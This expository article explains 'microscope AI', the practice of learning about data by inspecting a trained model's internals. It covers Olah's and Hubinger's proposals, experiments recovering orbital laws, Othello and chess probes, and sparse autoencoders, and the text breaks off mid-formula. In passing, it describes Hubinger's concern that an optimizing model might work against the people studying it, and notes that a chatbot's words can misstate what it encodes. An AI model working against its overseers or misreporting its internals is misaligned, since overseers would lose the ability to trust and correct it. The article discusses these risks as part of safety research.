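# Microscope AI: learning about the world by inspecting what trained models have learned

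## What microscope AI is, and how it differs from tools, oracles and agents

In microscope AI, people train a model on data and then study the inside of the model to learn about the data. They do not rely on the model's answers or let it act. A doctor might use a trained model to see patterns in a million eye scans, much as a biologist uses a microscope to see cells. Chris Olah, a researcher known for work on the insides of neural networks, proposed the idea as an alternative to building AI systems that pursue goals by themselves. Scientists with no special interest in AI safety have since used much the same method to look for discoveries in their own fields.

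### Networks, representations and features

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output the probability that the photograph shows a dog. The network computes the output in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Programmers write a training procedure to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The procedure runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

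Anyone who has the finished network can look at all of this, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda pointed out in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. A network consists of billions of numbers and some very simple arithmetic. Its parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets) are visible, and so are its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when processing a particular input. But nobody knows what the numbers mean, and interpretability is the field that tries to find out.

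*Visualizing Representations* (2015), an essay Olah wrote during an internship at Google, gives a small example of what can be found inside a network. The network has to tell which of two curves on a plane a point came from, and no straight line separates the curves. With only an input layer and an output layer, the network can only draw a straight line, so it gets some points wrong. Adding a hidden layer between them warps the plane and makes the curves easier to separate. Olah calls each layer's version of the data a representation. The same thing happens with pictures of handwritten digits, each of which is a list of 784 numbers. The ten digits are tangled together in the raw pixels, but they are much further apart after one hidden layer of a hundred neurons.

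A representation often has a structure that people can name. Networks that process language turn each word into a list of a couple of hundred numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. Words with similar meanings end up close together, and some directions in the space carry a meaning of their own. If v(word) stands for a word's position, then approximately

v(woman) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(king)

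so that one step, roughly "make it female", leads from man to woman and also from king to queen. Researchers call a property that a network encodes in this way a feature.

A predictive model takes an input and returns a guess, such as the next word of a sentence or tomorrow's temperature. The guess changes nothing in the world until somebody uses it. An agent, by contrast, chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and carries them out. Both can be built around the same kind of network.

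### From a telescope to a microscope

In 2015, Olah compared a neural network to a telescope. An astronomer can learn about a telescope by watching how it magnifies the sky, but the stars are the interesting part. Olah argued that we can likewise learn at least as much about the data as about the network from a picture of the network's representations.

The best example in *Visualizing Representations* is a map of Wikipedia. Researchers at Google had trained a network to predict which words occur in a passage, which gave every English article a position in a space where similar articles are close together. Olah flattened a random sample of the articles onto a page, and a large share fell into clusters for sports, music, films, species and science. The size of the sports cluster surprised Olah, who then worked out that individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons tend to get their own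 articles. Inspecting what the network had learned thus led to a modest discovery about Wikipedia, though Olah was not sure the map was terribly useful.

In another example from the essay, Olah looked at a network that translated English into French, at the point where it had read a whole English sentence and was about to start on the French one. The network's representation of the sentence depended mostly on the sentence's first word. We learn very little about English from this. Olah's two suggested explanations both concern the network: it was about to produce the first French word, and that word may be the hardest to get, since later ones can build on what came before. Anyone who wants to learn about the world from a model has to distinguish patterns that reflect the world from patterns that reflect how the network works, and a picture of the representation isn't enough to tell them apart.

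Inspecting a model primarily reveals facts about its training data. Olah took the direction from "woman" to "man" in word embeddings derived from Wikipedia and other text, and looked up the words furthest along it. These were about the military, leadership and sports, while words in the opposite direction were about pregnancy, romance and healthcare. Olah read these lists as a reflection of culture through its use of language, and warned that a different body of text would give different lists.

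Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen discussed a related idea in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). They complained that people mostly picture AI as an oracle that solves problems for them, which they called cognitive outsourcing. They preferred cognitive transformation, in which people take new concepts from the machine and think with them. Their main demonstration was a font design tool built on a network that had learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe each letter shape with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 pixels of its image. To make a control for boldness, they averaged the 40 numbers over some bold fonts and over some that were not bold, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a little of this difference to any font's numbers makes the font bolder.

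When the font tool makes a capital A bolder, it moves the bar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, so the hole stays open. Thickening every stroke equally would soon fill it. Professional designers make the same adjustments to keep the letter legible. The model learned this rule without anyone programming it in, but Carter and Nielsen admitted that the rule was only implicit in the model. A person could use the tool for years without learning it, and they themselves recognised it by looking at the letters the tool produced. They would have liked the model to make such principles explicit. They also pointed out that models learn less welcome regularities. In some models of faces, the control that adds a smile also makes the face more feminine, because more of the women in the training photographs were smiling.

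The term "microscope AI" reached a wider audience through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a forum post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Hubinger had talked at length with Olah but labelled the post as his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah replied in the comments that the description was pretty accurate, that the idea owed a great deal to Carter and Nielsen, and that Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

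In Hubinger's account, people working on AI safety had more or less accepted that somebody would build agents, dangerous or not. Olah thought people could instead train a predictive model on a lot of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use those insights to decide what to do. Olah liked to explain the difference with Google Translate, which takes a sentence in one language and returns it in another. To do that, the network must contain a good deal of knowledge about how languages work, but users never see it. One could imagine an interface to exactly the same network that showed users all of this knowledge instead of translations.

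### Where the value comes from

This contrast gives the most useful definition. What makes something microscope AI is that people get the value from its internals.

| System | What people take from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The effects of its actions | A program that runs experiments with a laboratory robot |
| Tool or oracle | Its outputs | Google Translate |
| Model simple enough to read | Its parameters, which have a plain meaning from the start | Linear regression |
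| Microscope AI | What people find by interpreting its internals | An interface to the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate |

Olah made similar distinctions two years later in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). He said that agents act, oracles give wise advice, and a microscope helps people understand the world better. He thought microscope AI would be harder to achieve than the others and probably less competitive, and he said he found the idea beautiful.

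In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) begin by asking why anyone would want a model's internals if its outputs are correct. They imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. It would transform science, but scientists would still not be satisfied, because they want to grasp how the predictions come about. Krenn and colleagues borrow a criterion for this from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing the exact calculation. This is also a reasonable test for microscope AI, since a person who has inspected a model should be able to apply the insight to a new case without using the computer.

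Krenn and colleagues also use the phrase "computational microscope", but they mean computer simulations that show what no experiment can yet observe. One example simulates how the molecules of the coronavirus's spike protein move, and it changed how researchers thought about the sugar chains attached to such proteins. These simulations don't involve inspecting a trained network. Krenn and colleagues discuss that separately, under "resource of inspiration", together with other ways in which computers give scientists ideas. In one case, researchers trained a network on astronomical positions as seen from the Earth and found coordinates centred on the Sun in its internal representation. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues noted that all the concepts recovered in this kind of work were already known, and they called extracting unknown ones the most important challenge.

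### A strict definition and a loose one

Hubinger later turned the idea into a recipe in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). It has two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on the data you want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model is not performing any optimization.
2. Use the same tools to understand what the model has learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

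Optimization here means searching through possibilities for the one that does best on some objective. The check is part of the method because Hubinger meant microscope AI to be a safe route to advanced AI, and a model that optimizes for something might work against the people studying it.

The check may be hard even to define. Hubinger points out that a rich enough model of the world can answer questions such as "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?", and that it probably has to run some kind of search to do so. A model that predicts a chess master's moves is a plausible example. The master chooses those moves by optimizing, so the easiest way to predict them may be to optimize too. A strict reading of the recipe could therefore rule out many of the models most worth inspecting.

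*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, defines microscope AI as the use of interpretability for knowledge discovery. Researchers train a network to model a data set, then interpret the network to see which predictors it found, some of which may be new. Safety is not part of this definition. The survey's examples include chess concepts that researchers extracted from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters, a network that revealed how defendants' faces affect judges' decisions, and another that picked out previously unknown aspects of the shape of immune cells. The survey adds that most scientists cannot yet work this way, because few people have the necessary expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject itself.

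One of Sharkey and colleagues' examples fits even the loose definition badly. In it, researchers used a language model to turn psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, then used the graph to generate hypotheses. Going by that description, the value lies in what the model wrote about the articles, so the researchers were using it as a tool. If any discovery made with the help of AI counted as microscope AI, the term would no longer distinguish one way of using AI for discovery from another.

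### Hard cases

Linear regression, which is about two centuries old, technically meets the definition of microscope AI. Suppose a statistician fits house prices to floor area and age. The coefficient on floor area gives the price of an extra square metre, and the statistician may care about that number without ever using the model to predict a price. The value then comes from the inside of the model. But the coefficient takes no work to interpret, because the statistician decided in advance that floor area was a variable and that its effect was linear. Sharkey and colleagues see this as the weakness of traditional methods, which depend on what people already believe, usually assume linear relationships, and cannot handle very large data sets that mix text, images and measurements.

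Olah once went further and argued, in a footnote to *Visualizing Representations*, that no readable model could ever solve a problem like vision. Olah reasoned that people understand the simpler kinds of model, so if one could recognise objects in pictures, people would understand how to do it, and they don't. Olah said this was not a proof, and it isn't, because a short formula can still be new to everyone. Whether a simple model would do needs checking for each problem, and if one predicts as well as the network, there is little reason to use the network.

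DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A biologist who uses a predicted shape to design a drug is using the system's output. For this reason, Krenn and colleagues called AlphaFold a black box and an oracle, though they allowed that it might help people reach new understanding in the future. If the biologist compares a thousand predicted shapes and discovers a new regularity, that knowledge still comes from the outputs. However much the biologist learns this way, it isn't microscope AI, which is defined by how the knowledge is obtained. To use AlphaFold as a microscope, the biologist would have to search its layers for whatever it has learned about why chains of amino acids fold as they do.

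Go illustrates the difference between learning from a model's output and learning from its internals. Programs stronger than any human have been available to players for years. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, observed that these programs had changed how people think about the game, with players studying output such as the openings the programs choose in the corners and the winning chances they assign to each move. He knew of no new knowledge about Go that had come from looking inside the programs, although some researchers had tried to visualise what goes on there, and he was not sure whether the reason was a lack of effort.

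A chatbot is harder to classify. It answers questions by producing text, as an oracle does, but one that explains things well also seems to fit Olah's description, in the 80,000 Hours interview, of an AI that "shares its understanding of the world with us". In the discussion of Hubinger's post, Steven Byrnes counts microscopes as a sort of oracle, since both exist to answer people's questions. Byrnes cares more about whether the system takes into account what its outputs will do to the person who reads them, and suggests avoiding this by having people build the interface separately instead of letting it arise from training. People build a microscope's interface and can examine it, whereas training shapes the whole path from what a chatbot's network encodes to the words on the screen. Those words can omit or misstate what the network encodes, and the reader cannot tell from the words alone.

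A system that has learned to play chess fits Sharkey and colleagues' definition but not Hubinger's. It picks moves in order to win rather than modelling a data set, which makes it a small agent, so it would fail the check in Hubinger's recipe. Yet AlphaZero is the first example Sharkey and colleagues give. There is a good scientific reason to include such systems, because a program that plays far better than people has probably found something that people have not. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, a related Go program, Olah supposed that it must contain abstractions no human player has and hoped that people could understand them with enough effort, though he called his answer wild speculation.

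An AI agent could also do the inspecting. For example, people might ask it to study a large model of the human genome and summarize what the model has learned. The genome model still serves as a microscope, but the people receive an answer from the agent, as they would from an oracle. If they can check the summary against the genome model's internals, they are in much the same position as a professor with a research assistant. Otherwise, they are relying on two systems they do not understand instead of one. Hubinger allowed for automation in the original 2019 proposal, writing that the insights might inform actions either with a human in the loop or "in some automated way". The automated version can leave out human understanding altogether, in which case it differs little from an ordinary agent with an internal model of the world.

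### A kind of system, or a way of using one

A disagreement about what a microscope is underlies several of these cases. Two commenters on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* debated the question in 2019. Gurkenglas held that microscopes and oracles are different kinds of system, because an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, while a microscope only has to build an internal model of the situation in front of it, which people then extract by inspecting its internals. Ofer replied that somebody has to train the microscope too, and that a model trained to predict the next word of a text also seems to have an incentive to give good answers, in this case to the question of what the next word is. For Ofer, the difference lies in what people do with the model after training.

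Ofer seems to be right about most existing systems. Google Translate is a tool to its users, and it would be a microscope to a linguist who could read its internals. The same goes for a chess program or a chatbot, and people could also read an agent's internals while it works. Any model can therefore be used as a microscope, whatever its makers built it for. Microscope AI in the full sense means that people train a model only in order to read it, without using its outputs or giving it tasks. Research described as microscope AI includes both kinds. The network behind the finding about judges served only to help researchers discover what sways judges, whereas DeepMind built AlphaZero to win games, and researchers read its internals afterwards.

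A new concept is equally useful to a scientist whichever kind of system it came from. The kind of system matters a great deal to Olah's proposal, though, because inspecting an agent's internals may teach people a lot but still leaves them with an agent that can act.

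## When a good predictor has learned the structure of its subject

Microscope AI rests on the premise that a model which predicts well has learned something true about its subject. Astronomy gives the premise some support. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also explains much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this history to describe the hope that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, will also progress from predicting well to learning the underlying mechanism. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) claims more cautiously that a model that learns to predict the next item in sufficiently diverse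 data may implicitly learn how actions and events affect each other.

The argument has three steps:

1. Good prediction requires compression. A network cannot store every case, and a stored case is little help with a new one, so training favours rules that cover many cases.
2. The rules that compress the data best are real regularities of the subject.
3. People can find these regularities in the network and understand them.

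The first step seems safe. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens (units of a sequence, here mostly planets' coordinates). That is far more data than the network could store, and it still predicted orbits in solar systems that were not in its training data. The other two steps are harder to defend. Orbits are a good test of them because we already know what the network ought to contain.

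### Newton's law from a purpose-built network

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues tried to recover the law of gravitation from real data. They took NASA data on the motion of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from 1980 to 2013, at half-hour intervals. They used the first 30 years for training and the last three for testing.

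Lemos and colleagues' graph network links all 465 pairs of bodies. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and a number attached to each body, and returns a vector. They fixed the rest by hand. The vector on one body is the exact opposite of the vector on the other, as Newton's third law requires. The program adds the vectors on each body and divides the total by the body's number to get its acceleration, following Newton's second law, F = ma. So the vectors have to behave like forces and the numbers like masses. But the network was not given the masses or the rule for how force depends on mass and distance.

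After training, the network predicted accelerations with a relative squared error of about 0.2%. What it had learned about force was encoded in its weights, so Lemos and colleagues used symbolic regression to turn it into a formula. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation and the computer finds the coefficients, while symbolic regression has the computer search for the form as well. It assembles formulas from variables, constants and operations, tests them against examples, and keeps modifying the better ones. The search is slow because there are so many candidates. Ten symbols, for example, can form a trillion strings of length twelve. The search must also limit complexity, since a long enough formula can fit almost anything. The program scored each candidate by how much accuracy it gained over a simpler one, divided by how much complexity it added.

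Lemos and colleagues ran the search on 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs, allowing only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Out of more than a hundred million formulas, the highest score went to

**F** = −G M₁ M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law, in which the size of the force falls with the square of the distance.

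The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. The network's simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months, while the formula's stayed closer. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and hardly pull on anything else in the data, so the data contain little information about their masses for inspection to recover.

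This is microscope AI working as intended, but with a lot of help. Lemos and colleagues say that the result would not have been possible without building in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and that no method can discover theories without some assumptions. Their design also took care of the third step of the argument, since they had given the force a specific place in the network and so knew where to look for it.

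### A transformer that predicted orbits but not forces

Vafa and colleagues built no physics into their model. It was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, wrote the positions as sequences, and trained the transformer to continue them. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

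Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics by looking at how it generalised from a few examples of a new task. They did not inspect its internals because they thought that the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. The idea for their test comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, loosely, that no learning method beats another when averaged over every function that could have produced the data. A method that does well on some problems must therefore tend towards certain guesses when data are scarce. If the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should tend towards Newtonian guesses.

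Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer (trained it a little further) on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions in five separate samples. Each sample gave a different law, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. As a control, they gave a very simple program the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on that program's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times, so neither the examples nor the search method caused the transformer's failure.

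Vafa and colleagues largely accounted for one way the test could have been unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but an orbit around a much heavier star carries almost no information about that mass, because it cancels out of the planet's acceleration. In the symbolic regression experiment, they revealed two true force values from each test orbit, enough to fix the constant factors. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Its implied law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, correctly has force falling with distance but is still wrong.

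In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said the team was asking only whether models had progressed from prediction to understanding yet, not whether they ever could.

### What the orbit predictors had learned

The transformer had little need for Newton's law because Vafa and colleagues left the pull between planets out of their simulation. Every orbit was therefore an ellipse, which a model can predict using Kepler's geometry alone.

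Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that transformers do learn this geometry. They first identified a problem with the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as separate symbols, like words, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. It only partly succeeded. The best linear fit from its representations of the bins to the coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and circular orbits came out as fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute the accurate distances that an inverse-square law requires.

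Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on plain numbers, adding noise to the past positions to make the transformers robust to small errors. They then varied how many past positions a transformer was given, and checked how well they could read both the force on the planet and the dimensions and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit from the transformer's internals.

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
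|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because they give the planet's location and velocity. With a hundred positions, a transformer can fit an ellipse to the past and continue the curve. Lemos and colleagues may have succeeded partly because their network received only the current positions and had no past curve to fit.

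The transformers that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because a long history makes them less sensitive to noise. This complicates the second step of the argument, because the pressure to predict well can favour a description of the data over the mechanism behind it, and a more accurate model may be further from the mechanism than a less accurate one. Still, orbits are ellipses. Somebody who knew nothing of astronomy and read the ellipses out of this network would have made a real discovery, as Kepler did, but would still need Newton's laws to explain it. The premise seems to hold in a weaker form, which is that a good predictor has learned something true, though not necessarily the most fundamental truth or the one people were hoping for.

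Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute Vafa and colleagues' negative result more directly in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They argue that fine-tuning is a bad test because it changes the network under study. They repeated the orbit experiment, left the trained network unchanged, and read the force from it with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a known quantity from a representation. Across 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.05 for the network's own force predictions after fine-tuning. A linear model working from the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the probe's accuracy came from the network's representation.

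Internò and colleagues attribute the damage to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. That fits the experiment on our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass in their larger set and still got nonsense. The broader warning about fine-tuning is convincing, though, because fine-tuning can also make a network appear to have already learned something it hadn't. In a supernova simulation, the networks predicted badly and a linear probe found almost nothing about the gas's energy, yet fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71 because the network learned the new task during the test.

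Despite the correlation of 0.91, the transformer probably predicted orbits without using Newton's law, though it probably contained enough information to work out the force approximately. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained the correct 1/r² term plus a leftover term in distance and mass, and they call it an approximation. Liu and colleagues could also read the force fairly well from transformers that mostly fitted ellipses, so the two teams' results are compatible.

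Both teams also knew which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. It is a serious limitation for microscope AI, because a scientist looking for a new law has no true values to compare with the network's internals.

### What the training task leaves out

A similar gap appears in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on lists of moves, and more than 99% of the moves the networks ranked highest were legal. When they fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true one, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves.

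*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why a network trained to predict Othello moves also represents squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Predicting the next move directly trains the network to represent only the squares that do. Two indirect effects train it to represent the others. Later predictions can draw on what the network computed earlier in the game, and the network uses the same weights at every move, so what it learns for one position carries over to the rest. Rofin and colleagues retrained an Othello network and split each update to its weights into these parts. The direct part helped the network represent the squares that mattered for the next move and had no detectable effect on the others, while the indirect parts together helped with both. As a result, the network represented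 the whole board, but some squares were harder to read from it.

A model may learn a fact only weakly, or not at all, if the fact hardly affects its predictions, even when it is plain in the data. People who want to learn from a model therefore need to consider what its training task rewarded.

An agent's skill at a task is even weaker evidence of accurate internal knowledge than a model's skill at prediction. That is a reason, apart from safety, to prefer inspecting predictors over agents. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three systems that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to act on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Some systems earned high rewards although their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one system, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that had learned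 from reward and planned with the internal model alone. The versions that worked from images then did much worse at controlling the pendulum and a pole on a cart, so the removed parts had been making up for a bad model.

### Whether stronger models stay readable

Even if a network has learned the right regularities, people have to be able to understand them, and this might get harder as models improve. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah conjectures how the readability of models changes as they become more powerful. On his curve, the simplest models, such as linear regression, are clear. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As models become stronger still, their concepts become crisp and recognisable to people, and readability peaks at around human-level performance. Beyond that, the concepts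 remain crisp but become increasingly alien.

Olah's evidence for the rise was that better image classifiers tend to be easier to interpret. InceptionV1, for example, is clearer than the weaker AlexNet. The fall at the end was a hypothesis, and Hubinger suspected that it only reflected the limits of unaided human readers. He thought people with AI assistance might still be able to interpret the models. The disagreement matters because models that outperform people are among the most promising ones to inspect.

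Results from chess seem at first to support the alien end of the curve. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Using positions labelled by experts, they trained probes to detect whether each of six human concepts was present, such as control of the centre or a knight on a secure advanced square. Guessing would be right about half the time. The probes' accuracy reached up to 85% in the early layers but typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

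Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of a single model, which has only one playing strength, whereas Olah's curve compares models of different strengths. Late layers may also be less human-like simply because they have to produce a move and can drop information that earlier layers have already used. Rofin and colleagues saw something like this in Othello, where the squares that did not matter for the next move became relatively harder to read in deeper layers. But in Internò and colleagues' orbit network, the force became easier to read with depth, up to block 9.

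We also can't tell from a failed probe what replaced the concept. The score would be equally low if the replacement were a clear but alien concept, a muddled one or nothing. The concept could also have moved to another part of the representation, where two of the three probing methods would have missed it because they used only the token for the move under consideration. The third method used the whole sequence and also showed a decline, but it performed worst overall, at 57–67% on standard chess.

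Lomasov and colleagues' other experiment gives better evidence of how crisp the early concepts were. They had experts label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. Probes that had learned a concept from standard chess did worse on these positions. The paper reports a drop of 10–20%, but its detailed results show differences of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The model also plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess. Some of what looked like a human concept was probably tied to familiar arrangements of pieces.

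To test Olah's curve, researchers would have to look for the same concepts in a series of increasingly strong models, using the most readable layer of each. For models beyond human level, they would also need a way to find concepts that nobody has named yet.

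## Methods for reading out what a network has learned

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.) distinguishes two approaches to interpreting a network. In concept-based interpretability, researchers choose a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, they break the network into parts and try to work out what each part does. Starting from a concept is easier because researchers have a known answer to compare the network with, but they can find a concept that nobody has thought of only by starting from the network.

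Researchers combine several methods, each of which answers a different question.

| Method | Question | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Is a known property present? | Examples labelled with the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | What features are there? | Unlabelled examples, and a choice of how many features to look for |
| Gradient attribution | Which features drive the output? | A list of features and an output to explain |
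| Intervention | Does the output depend on this feature? | A feature to change |
| Counterfactual input | What does this feature look like? | A feature, and usually a program that generates realistic inputs |

### Probes

To build a probe, researchers run the network on examples for which they already know the answer, such as sentences they have labelled as past or present tense. They record the numbers at one layer and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from them:

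p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the numbers in the representation, fitting sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the total into a probability. The network stays unchanged. If the probe does much better than guessing on new examples, the representation contains the property in a form that is easy to read. The weights also give a direction in the representation along which the property increases.

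Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract information such as grammatical categories and sentence length from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues warn that finding information in a network has to be interpreted carefully. One danger is that the probe works out the information itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, the raw pixels of a photograph already contain the information that it shows a dog, and a probe as powerful as a good image classifier could extract it. Researchers therefore tend to keep probes simple and compare them with the same kind of model working from the raw data, as Internò and colleagues did with the planets' positions. The network may also carry information that has no effect on the output in question,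 such as the state of Othello squares that have no bearing on the next move.

Probes, like all supervised methods, learn from labelled examples, so they can only find what somebody thought to label. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers only understood this in retrospect. People might add by carrying digits, but a probe for carried digits would not have revealed the transformer's method.

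### Sparse autoencoders

Many researchers gave up on the obvious way to look for features without labels, which is to study one neuron (a unit that computes one of the numbers in a layer) at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with the example of one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent by web browsers, and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic.

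The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each. This can work if few features are present at once. A passage rarely involves Korean grammar, a web request and a citation at the same time, so the whole pattern of activity is usually enough to determine which feature is present, even though features share neurons.

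A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network that rewrites a list of activations **x** as a sum of features:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction that stands for a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. The number of features m is usually larger than the number of neurons. To get the strengths, the autoencoder multiplies **x** − **b** by a set of weights, adds a constant for each feature, and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity as small as possible:

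(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The error term keeps the features accurate. The other term penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder represents each input with few features. λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, both with an activation of 1.4, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and roughly (0.7, 0.7). It could rebuild the activations from (1, 0) and (0, 1) at a strength of 1.4 each, for a total of 2.8, or from the diagonal direction (0.7, 0.7) alone at a strength of 2.0. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the penalty is lower for the diagonal, so the autoencoder represents the activations with one feature instead of two.

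Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the researchers concentrated on one with 4,096. They could interpret its typical feature, even though they had not specified in advance what the autoencoder should find.

The list of features still depends on human choices. For example, a larger autoencoder may split one feature into several finer ones. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are what a network is really made of or just a convenient description. They also found no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder was working. They avoided some more powerful algorithms because these might have recovered features that the network could not access. Such a feature might still be a real pattern in the data, but the network would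 not have used it.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), a series of forum notes, estimates that when the best autoencoders' reconstructions replace a language model's activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Someone who reads only the features is therefore studying a much weaker model, and the error term may contain the subtle regularities that made the original worth studying.

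### Which features the output depends on

A list of features does not show which ones matter for a particular output. Gradient attribution gives a quick estimate. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is how fast the output changes as the feature's activation increases slightly, and the estimate is

contribution = activation × gradient

Imagine a network that reads DNA fragments from a blood sample and returns a disease score. It has features for the fragments' length, methylation (chemical tags attached to the DNA) and location in the genome. For one patient, the numbers might be as follows.

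| Feature | Activation | Gradient of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Methylation | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Location | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The model relies mainly on fragment length, which accounts for 3.0 of the total contribution of 3.3. But a probe could read all three properties from this network, and methylation has the highest activation, so a researcher who had only probes might spend months on methylation.

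The calculation compares each feature with an activation of zero, which isn't always the comparison people want. Suppose healthy people have an average activation of 1.9 for fragment length and 1.0 for methylation. Fragment length then accounts for only (2.0 − 1.9) × 1.5 = 0.15 of the difference in score between this patient and a typical healthy person, while methylation accounts for (3.0 − 1.0) × 0.1 = 0.2. Fragment length still contributes most of the patient's total score, but methylation contributes more to the difference.

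The gradient also describes only the effect of a small change. If a location feature raises the score until its activation reaches 0.5 and has no effect beyond that, its gradient at 1.0 is zero, even though removing the feature would lower the score.

To find out, researchers can remove the feature. They subtract its part of the sum from the representation, run the remaining layers on the result, and see how the output changes. They can also amplify the feature by adding more of its direction. With **h** for the representation and **d** for the direction, the two changes are

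remove: **h** − f**d**  
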